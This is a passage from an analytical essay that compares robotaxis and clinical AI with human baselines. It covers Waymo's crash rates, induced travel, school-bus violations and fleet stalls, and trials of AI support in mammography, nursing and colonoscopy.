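Injuries that don't happen because a robotaxi's seats are empty should count as injuries avoided. But often nobody would otherwise have driven the empty mile, and then the right comparison is with no driving at all. Such a mile adds risk, because an empty car can still hit a cyclist. Teoh and colleagues make a similar point, that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit of having fewer people in the cars.

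### Whether people travel more

Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, combined earlier studies of how automated cars would change the amount of driving. Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*, gives their average as a 5.95% increase in vehicle miles, with 5.3% for shared cars and 6.9% for unshared cars. Streetsblog California's *Study* gives the number of studies as 26, but William Riggs, a critic of the work, puts it at 25.

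Miles driven may increase because people who can read or work in the car mind long trips less, and may even move further from work. People who take the train because they dislike driving may switch to robotaxis. Cars also add miles when they drive empty.

A 6% increase in miles driven is far too small to cancel Waymo's advantage. If every car had a crash rate 68% below the human rate and drove 6% more, crashes would still fall by 66%. If the crash rate were only 5% lower, crashes would rise slightly.

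But the 6% may not mean much. Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that most of these studies are simulations whose assumptions produce the result. A travel model assigns a monetary cost to each hour spent in a car. Researchers lower that cost for automated cars because the passenger can do something else, so the model necessarily predicts more travel. Few of the studies use observed data on what riders of automated cars do.

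The objection seems right that the direction of the result follows largely from the assumptions. The size is not well established either. In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) reviewed earlier simulations and found predicted increases from 4% to 90%.

Riggs goes further and argues that the models inflate the increase, because the empty share of Waymo's miles fell from about 63% to 44%. This argument is weaker, since a falling empty share doesn't show whether people make more trips, and Abdelhalim's figures show that the share has stopped falling. Some models have probably underestimated empty miles. In one simulation in the review, shared cars added about 10% to total miles by moving between passengers, while Waymo's cars in California drove 87 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger. A fleet that served a whole city would drive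 fewer empty miles per passenger mile, since the next passenger would usually be closer, but the ratio would have to fall a lot to match the simulation.

Harb and colleagues used a more direct method, based on the idea that a family-owned automated car is rather like a car with a chauffeur. They gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for 60 hours in one week and tracked their travel. The participants used their own cars and paid for their own fuel. Their total distance was 83% higher than in the weeks before and after, and trips with only the chauffeur in the car made up 21% of the increase. One retired woman, who had warned the researchers that she would be a poor subject because she rarely left her neighbourhood, more than tripled her car travel.

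The larger experiment, *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022), gave chauffeurs to 43 households around Sacramento for one or two weeks. Their cars travelled 60% more miles, or 33% more without the empty trips. Many of the empty miles came from sending the car home to avoid paying for parking, then calling it back. The increase was only 18% for families with children, perhaps because their weeks were already full, and 121% for older participants.

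These experiments measure what people did, which most of the simulations can't, but a week with a chauffeur is unusual. Participants may have saved up outings for it, and a third agreed that they had moved some activities. Leaving out trips that started or ended outside the Sacramento region lowers the increase from 60% to 44%. But 70% thought they would have used a real automated car more, and several avoided trips out of consideration for the driver. One cancelled a late-night outing because she wanted the chauffeur early the next morning.

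The larger problem is that the chauffeur stands in for a car that the household owns. Robotaxi passengers pay for every ride, and the company earns nothing from empty miles, so it has good reason to cut them. The 60% figure is therefore a poor forecast for Waymo, though it would be a better one once people can buy self-driving cars. If driving rose by 60%, the cars would need a crash rate per mile at least 37.5% below the human rate to keep the number of crashes from rising. With Waymo's 68% reduction, crashes would still fall by about half, but with a 10% reduction they would rise by 44%.

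One participant in the Sacramento experiment had a disability that prevented them from driving and went everywhere by public transport. With the chauffeur, their car travel rose from almost nothing to about 350 miles a week, and their commuting time halved. In a count of crashes, nearly all of this travel is additional risk, but it was probably the most valuable travel in the experiment, which is a reason not to treat extra miles as waste.

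### What the passengers would have done instead

There is more evidence on how Uber and Lyft passengers would otherwise have travelled than there is for robotaxi passengers. 48 Hills (2024) quotes a study of ride-hailing in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and San Diego in which more than half of the trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or were new travel. Public transport was the most common alternative. Only 5.8% were trips that people would not otherwise have made.

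A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus trip is much like a new trip, because the bus still runs and the robotaxi is an extra vehicle on the road. It adds to the danger for everybody else, whereas a robotaxi that replaces a private car trip also takes a car off the road. The bus passenger also gives up one of the safest ways to travel. If enough passengers switch, the operator may cut the service, but that puts more people into cars and does little to reduce crashes.

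People who walk or cycle pose little danger to others but are exposed to danger from cars, so switching to a robotaxi may make them safer while making the street slightly more dangerous for everyone else.

Robotaxi passengers may differ from Uber passengers, and the evidence about them is only suggestive. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* finds higher demand in walkable areas with many jobs and mixed land uses, which are also the areas where people can most easily manage without a car. An Uber policy director told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that automated cars could expand the market and "not simply replace existing trips".

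The table below shows how many passenger miles must replace miles in human-driven cars for crashes not to rise. The calculation includes Waymo's empty miles and assumes that all other passenger miles displace no risk. For the last column, it also assumes that ride-hailing cars are empty for 40% of their miles and that their drivers crash at the average rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million passenger miles | Break-even share if the rest of the miles replace private cars | Break-even share if they replace ride-hailing |
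|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes (insurance institute) | 2.4 | 59% | 35% |
| Injury crashes (insurance institute) | 0.5 | 35% | 21% |
| Injury crashes (Waymo) | 1.25 | 33% | 20% |

The first row means that total crashes rise unless at least 59% of Waymo's passenger miles replace miles in private cars, or at least 35% replace miles in an Uber or similar service. For injury crashes, the thresholds are a third for private cars and a fifth for services like Uber.

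If robotaxi passengers resemble the ride-hailing passengers in the California study, fewer than half of their trips replace a car that somebody would have driven just for them. Waymo could then be adding minor crashes overall while still preventing injuries. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out the risks of the walking and cycling that robotaxis replace, and because many passengers would otherwise have called an Uber, for which the threshold is much lower. On this evidence, Waymo probably reduces total injuries, but by less than the roughly 80% reduction on each mile it replaces.

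A company whose cars were only 10% safer than human drivers would fail this test badly. If it had Waymo's share of empty miles, it would have more crashes per passenger mile than private cars, even if all its passengers had switched from driving.

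## Robotaxi failures that crash rates miss

Crash rates don't count a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance if it hits nothing. They also leave out what a car does after a collision and what happens to a passenger who needs help. These failures are harder than crashes to compare with human ones, because the human figures are often missing and sometimes nobody has worked out what to count.

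### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses but driving on too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software contains a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After an August update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved on. The rule was older than the update and hadn't caused this behaviour before, so records of earlier driving would not have shown the problem.

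NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo had installed a fix in all its cars by November 17. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept reporting violations. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, and Topka (2025) wrote on NHTSA's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* to ask whether Waymo would. Waymo evidently didn't, because one of its cars passed an Austin school bus just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The district had counted 24 violations by then, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally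 Pass School Buses*.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Both statements can be true, since the later violations may have come mostly in the winter, and not every violation leads to a citation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating separately. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report to take one to two years.

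Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety chief said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than people are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The recall report mentions that Waymo looked at how often human drivers commit this violation, but it gives no figures.

The January 12 incident shows why the claim is plausible but hard to check. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four human drivers then passed the bus illegally. The Waymo had sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker wrongly answered no. The Waymo then passed the bus illegally too, as did the human driver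 behind it.

A fair rate would be the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which the vehicle passes illegally. The five-to-one ratio doesn't give that rate, because nobody knows how many of each kind of vehicle met a stopped bus in Austin and waited. Miles are the wrong unit because a Waymo drives most of its miles with no school bus in sight. Cameras on Austin's buses film any vehicle that fails to stop, so they could supply the violation counts for both groups, but somebody would still have to count the vehicles that stopped. The comparison should also use the same roads and hours, because an oncoming driver on a wide road probably fails to notice a stopped bus more often than the driver right behind it.

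Some violations are more dangerous than others. In one Austin case, a Waymo stopped briefly for a school bus, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo points out that its sensors kept working as the cars passed the buses, which must reduce the risk to a child in plain view. But the sensors can't detect a child hidden behind a bus, and the girl in Santa Monica ran out from behind an SUV.

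On this evidence, I don't think anyone outside Waymo can tell whether its cars pass school buses more or less often than people do. But the record shows that a fix sent to every car didn't end the violations. Being able to correct the whole fleet quickly is one of the main advantages automated cars have over human drivers, and here it worked less well than Waymo had said.

### A whole fleet stalling together

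On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it can go. At about 5 p.m., these requests began to arrive faster than the staff could answer them, leaving cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service an hour later.

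In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news reports mistook stops for vehicles and reported more than 1,500 stalled cars. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

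The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describe a worse evening, in which a stalled Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third to make room for more crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

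Crash rates don't capture any of this, including the fact that the cars stalled together. A common-cause failure can leave the average failure rate unchanged while making the worst day far worse. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each stalls once in 1,000 days on average. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each day, and a day with ten or more stalls would come roughly once in 25,000 years. Now suppose the cars stall only when a shared fault stops all 1,000 at once, which happens on average once in 1,000 days. The average is still one stall a day. In a 100-day trial, the first fleet would have about 100 stalls, while the second would have a 90% chance of having none.

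The cars in San Francisco shared remote human operators as well as software. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but in a power cut they need it at the same time. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a bad system for sorting the requests could make the delays keep growing. Some robotaxis also blocked others, so clearing the jam may have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that handles each car separately.

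Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. It says it now gets an alert when requests about unlit traffic lights surge, and that it can mark an area as having no power so that cars there send fewer requests. From July 2026, a California law required robotaxi companies to connect emergency crews to a human within 30 seconds.

These are sensible changes, but they deal with one cause, and other causes have stopped fleets since:

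- On March 31, 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports. A commentary, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), blames a lost connection to Baidu's servers. Baidu itself had still not published the cause when it quietly resumed part of the service in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).
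- On July 4, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed a tow truck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).
- On November 18, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, as Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes. It had at least seen this one coming. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand.

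Many human drivers can also fail at once, for instance on icy roads, and dark traffic lights confuse them too. San Francisco's emergency line took about 40% more calls than usual on the day of the power cut, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers would require data on how many minutes each kind of car delayed emergency vehicles, per car in the area, both on ordinary days and in emergencies. The city didn't collect this. It found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that day and six on the previous Saturday, but those figures compare robotaxis on two different days, not robotaxis with human drivers. Even without data, it seems clear that one difference is that a firefighter can usually get a human driver to move by shouting.

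The harm recorded so far is small compared with the roughly 840 injury crashes that Waymo has avoided, by its own figures. The city's filing identifies three emergency responses that Waymo's cars obstructed on the day of the power cut, and there have been others, including an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. But this record comes from fairly small fleets and fairly mild emergencies, and Waymo reportedly plans to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. San Francisco is worried about a major earthquake, with fires, broken roads and no phone signal. An average over 271 million ordinary miles provides almost no evidence of how the cars would behave in those conditions.

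### After the first impact

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to federal prosecutors that the report was false. It also recalled its software so that cars would stay stopped after similar crashes. Clearing the road is right after most minor collisions. As with the school buses, the programmers had written a reasonable rule, and the car applied it when doing so was dangerous.

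A crash count records this as one crash with an injured pedestrian. A count that separates crashes by severity may reflect the extra injury, but not its cause. A simulation that compares impact speeds, as Waymo's did for Santa Monica, ends before this kind of failure begins.

The human baseline would have to show how many drivers stop at once, look under the car, and call an ambulance in the first minute after they hit someone. It would also have to include those who drive away, as the driver who first hit this woman did, so the average person may not set a very high standard here either.

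Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that the public will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it. Few people can imagine driving off with someone under the car, so Cruise failed that test badly. The test is a poor measure of overall safety because it ignores the crashes that people cause and a robotaxi wouldn't. It is better at finding failures that nobody thought to count, which engineers can then test for directly.

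### Passengers without a driver

Taxi drivers also do things besides driving. They notice when a passenger has fainted, can take a sick person straight to hospital, and close doors that passengers leave open. Gioino reports that Waymo has paid delivery couriers to close doors left open on its cars, and Smith mentions a Waymo that failed to detect a stowaway in its trunk.

Waymo replaces some of this with remote support. Passengers can call for help through the screen or the app, and staff contact them when the software detects that a trip has been interrupted. This works better for a passenger in a stalled car than for one who has fainted, who can't press a button and whose trip may otherwise be going normally, with no interruption for the software to detect.

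A similar arrangement worked for some of the Wuhan passengers but not others. One told a reporter that someone answered the emergency button within seconds, offered a refund and let them get out. But according to ifeng, a passenger on an elevated road got no useful help from the button or the screen and waited nearly two hours for the police.

The same problem is more serious when the passenger is a child. California doesn't let robotaxis carry unaccompanied minors, and Waymo has asked the state to lift the ban. It argues that the risks are much like those of ride-hailing and public transport, which minors already use. I think this is only partly right, because a bus or an Uber has an adult on board who can see that a child is in trouble or has got out at the wrong place. But an Uber driver is also a stranger alone in a car with the child, and a robotaxi removes that danger.

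A driver may also deter one passenger from harassing another, but some drivers harass passengers themselves. A useful baseline would include the number of assaults per ride, including those by drivers, and how long sick passengers wait for help. For a teenager who would otherwise walk home at night, a robotaxi should be compared with walking rather than with a taxi.

### Supervised driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation. Waymo's cars are Level 4, so within set areas and conditions they need nobody ready to take over. In its filing, Waymo asks California to stop companies from calling Level 2 services "driverless" or "robotaxi". Waymo competes with Tesla and so has a commercial interest in the rule, but the distinction matters for interpreting crash rates.

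Watching a car that drives itself well is a new task. No human baseline exists for it, because people used to do the driving instead. It is also an awkward task, since the better the software gets, the less there is to notice. The crash rate of the pair is roughly the rate at which the software makes dangerous errors, multiplied by the share of them that the person misses. These numbers are invented:

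| | Dangerous software errors per million miles | Share the person misses | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early software, alert supervisor | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Better software, bored supervisor | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Better software, no supervisor | 10 | 100% | 10 |

If a person driving alone has 4 crashes per million miles, both supervised versions crash less often than that, but either version of the software driving alone would crash more often. The supervisor and software together also crash more often when the software becomes ten times better, because the supervisor stops paying attention. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would see a dangerous error about once a year with the early software but about once a decade with the better version, which makes it hard to stay ready for one.

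Real figures for supervised systems are also hard to interpret because drivers choose when to switch the system on. Many use it mostly on freeways, where crashes per mile are rarer anyway. In one carmaker's figures, a more automated mode seemed to have a 43% lower crash rate than a less automated one, but adjusting for freeway driving reduced the difference to 10%. If a driver takes over when the road gets difficult, the riskiest miles also count as human driving.

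A fairer comparison would follow the same drivers in the same cars on similar roads, with the system on and off, and would attribute crashes just after the driver takes over to the system. It would show whether using the system is safer than driving unaided, but not whether the software can drive alone. To determine that, researchers would need a record of every time the driver stepped in and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

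The evidence on Tesla's own robotaxis is inconclusive. Gioino lists collisions in Austin with trees, poles, buses and trucks in a single month, but doesn't say how many miles the cars drove or whether a person was supervising them.

Waymo's crash rate also depends partly on people. Robotaxi companies around the world rely on remote staff to varying degrees, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo's staff respond when the cars request help and don't watch every mile, so the software is responsible for far more of the crash rate than it is in a Tesla with a supervisor. But the published rate describes cars that can nearly always get prompt help, which they couldn't get on the evening of the power cut.

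## AI that helps clinicians read scans

To compare robotaxis with human drivers, researchers have to estimate the human crash rate from police records and guess how many rides replaced a human-driven trip. Breast screening avoids both problems. The health service decides how many women to invite, and someone has to read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) whether or not AI helps. So the AI does only tasks that people would otherwise do, and researchers can measure the human baseline directly by randomly assigning which scans get AI support.

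### The Swedish mammography trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Software randomly assigned each mammogram to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher, and radiologists were told to finish their own reading before turning the marks on.

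Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed the women for two years to find the cancers that screening hadn't caught.

| | Two radiologists, no AI | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms (women called back who had no cancer) | 765 | 772 |
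| Cancers that appeared between screenings | about 93 | about 82 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers in 44% fewer readings, with nearly the same number of false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers narrowly met their goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

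Random assignment makes this comparison much stronger than any of the robotaxi ones. Both groups came from the same invited population and differ only by chance in age, family history and everything else that affects cancer. Assignment happened after the scan, so the AI couldn't influence who turned up. Only 172 of 106,106 women declined to take part. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. The AI group includes 342 scans that the software failed to process, so the results reflect some of the AI's breakdowns. The main weakness is that the radiologists knew which group they were reading.

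The human baseline here is two radiologists. Topol, an American cardiologist, points out that only one radiologist reads each mammogram in the United States, so AI has no second reader to replace there and might save less work. Within Europe, the gains do seem to carry over to other countries. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* lists increases from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers detected per thousand screenings in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany, although neither programme assigned women at random.

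### Cancers that would never have caused harm

The percentage was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, mostly because radiologists found more cancers at screening, not because far fewer went undetected. The percentage is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared afterwards. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. If all 76 had been harmless, and just as many cancers had appeared afterwards as in the control group, the percentage would still have risen to 78.4%.

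The women were assigned to the two groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had a tumour. But doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, a gap that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The control group therefore probably contained several dozen women whose tumours nobody had found by the end of the two years. Some of those tumours would grow until they were found at the next screening or the woman felt a lump. Others would never cause any trouble. Finding one of these is called *overdiagnosis*, and it leads to surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, for a disease the woman would never have noticed.

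Overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the patient, doesn't show up in the false-positive or false-negative rate. The pathologist confirms that the cells are cancerous, so the trial counts it as a correct detection. The per-task comparison therefore leaves out this harm, and a more sensitive reader can cause more of it.

The types of cancer give some idea of how common overdiagnosis was. Of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue, but these were mostly small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. About 21 of the 53 belonged to the more aggressive subtypes, and the other 32 or so were presumably mostly luminal A, a slow-growing type. The remaining 23 cancers were *in situ*, still confined to where they began. *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ* explains that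 only some cancers of this kind ever become invasive, but doctors often treat them much like invasive ones because they can't tell which will. About half of the 23 in MASAI were high-grade, and none were of the lowest grade, where overdiagnosis is the biggest worry.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this pattern as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is probably right for many of the extra cancers. But we would expect screening to find small tumours that haven't spread both when it catches dangerous cancers early and when it catches harmless ones, so the pattern can't distinguish benefit from overdiagnosis.

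Researchers have disagreed for decades about how common overdiagnosis is in ordinary screening. AuntMinnie's *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening* (2017) reports a Danish estimate that a third of the tumours found are overdiagnosed. An English study of about 57,000 women with breast cancer found a low rate, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*. The estimates depend on whether researchers count in situ cancers and how long they follow women after screening stops. If the Danish estimate applied to the extra cancers found in MASAI, about 25 women would have had treatment they didn't need, and about 51 would have had earlier treatment for a cancer that needed it. The share of overdiagnosis among these extra cancers could be higher, because a cancer that two radiologists would have overlooked may be less dangerous than average.

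*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths. Longer follow-up would help show whether the AI overdiagnosed. If the control group's cancer count catches up over the next few screening rounds, the AI mostly found cancers earlier, but if the gap remains, many of the extra cancers it found were harmless. This comparison works only if both groups get the same kind of screening in the meantime.

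### Whether radiologists read more scans

In MASAI, the invitation letters fixed the number of scans, so the trial couldn't show what a health service would do with the time it saves. The reading time that used to cover 100 women would now cover about 179. If a programme screened that many, it would have 79% more false alarms, even though each woman's risk of one hadn't changed.

There seems to be no direct evidence yet that AI increases the number of scans, but volumes are likely to rise anyway. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies, while programmes are short of radiologists. The guidelines would cause the increase, but AI could let programmes screen these women sooner. Their alternative to AI-supported screening would be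 no screening, so MASAI's comparison with two radiologists wouldn't apply to them. Radiologists might also spend the time AI saves on biopsies or talking to patients, which would add no scans.

### Clinicians and AI together

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who didn't, and did not test the AI alone. That was a sensible choice, because how well clinicians perform with AI can't be predicted from how well the clinicians and the AI perform separately. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Access to GPT-4, by now an old model, made almost no difference to their scores. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

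Clinicians using AI can also do worse than clinicians alone on the cases the AI gets wrong. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their typical detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI misses 20% of cancers and that radiologists accept everything it correctly flags. If they still found 71% of the cancers it missed, they would miss 5.8% of all cancers. If they found only 39%, they would miss 12.2%. That is still better than the AI alone, but about twice the miss rate that separate tests of the radiologists and the AI would predict. The experiment was small, and its organisers deliberately included many AI errors, so the real loss may be smaller.

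AI sometimes changes which mistakes people make. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Without AI, they found 307 of the 379 cancers and correctly cleared 255 of the 379 healthy women. With AI, they found 284 cancers and cleared 326 healthy women. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many false alarms one would accept to find one more cancer. The trade-off could differ in real screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, as it did in the MASAI trial.

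The clearest evidence about misleading advice comes from nursing. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports the study behind the Ohio State and AI Frontiers articles on how AI support can go wrong. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They worked under four conditions: no AI, an AI estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes pointing out relevant data, and both the estimate and the notes.

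Nurses performed well if they were more concerned about patients heading for an emergency than about the others. According to AI Frontiers, they did 53% to 67% better than they did unaided when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A loss of 100% means that the nurses could no longer tell the two kinds of patient apart, and a bigger loss means that they worried more about the wrong ones. The AI got some cases wrong that nurses found easy on their own. Ohio State University reports that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had.

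Most participants were students, and the cases were chosen to include the AI's worst predictions as well as its best, so these figures don't describe an average nursing shift. An AI that is seldom badly wrong could help nurses overall while making a few emergencies much easier to miss. A trial like MASAI does measure the average effect, since its totals include any cancers that radiologists missed because the AI missed them, but it doesn't show how many of those there were.

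### Unaided detection after AI arrives

Using AI may also affect how well clinicians perform without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 these centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before they introduced it, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to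 10.5).

With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%. This was 2.9 points higher than in unaided colonoscopies from the same months but 3.1 points lower than in those from before the AI arrived, though the second difference could be due to chance. Whether the AI looks helpful or harmful therefore depends on the comparison. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may also have exaggerated the benefit of AI, if the doctors in their control groups had grown used to working with it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI before.

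The question applies to MASAI too, since the same radiologists read for both groups. Without AI, they found 5.1 cancers per thousand among the first 80,000 women and 5.0 over the whole trial. There is no sign of a steep decline, but the radiologists had been using AI from the start, so neither rate measures how they read before using it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the Polish doctors lost skill. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were therefore busier and may have been seeing different patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection by the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while detection by the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. Five doctors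 account for about two-thirds of the drop, and some of it may be a return to normal after an unusually high detection rate in autumn. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, asks in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* whether people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, or had just changed their habits.

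A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. This time the researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

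| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate was a 31% reduction, and the Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of that size. The less experienced doctors did better with AI and showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed, although some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

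Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had given it up completely. Doctors who are used to AI might pay less attention on days without it, then recover once it is gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection held up after AI arrived, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. On balance, a lasting loss of skill looks unlikely in experienced doctors, but a temporary lapse remains possible. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested doctors who had never learned to work without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI performed better colonoscopies later, but it compared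 only six doctors.

### The human fallback

If a cyberattack disables the AI, a hospital has to rely on its clinicians to read scans without it. If their unaided performance has fallen since the AI was introduced, the human baseline from before deployment overstates how well they will do. That baseline is still the right one for judging whether introducing the AI was a good idea.

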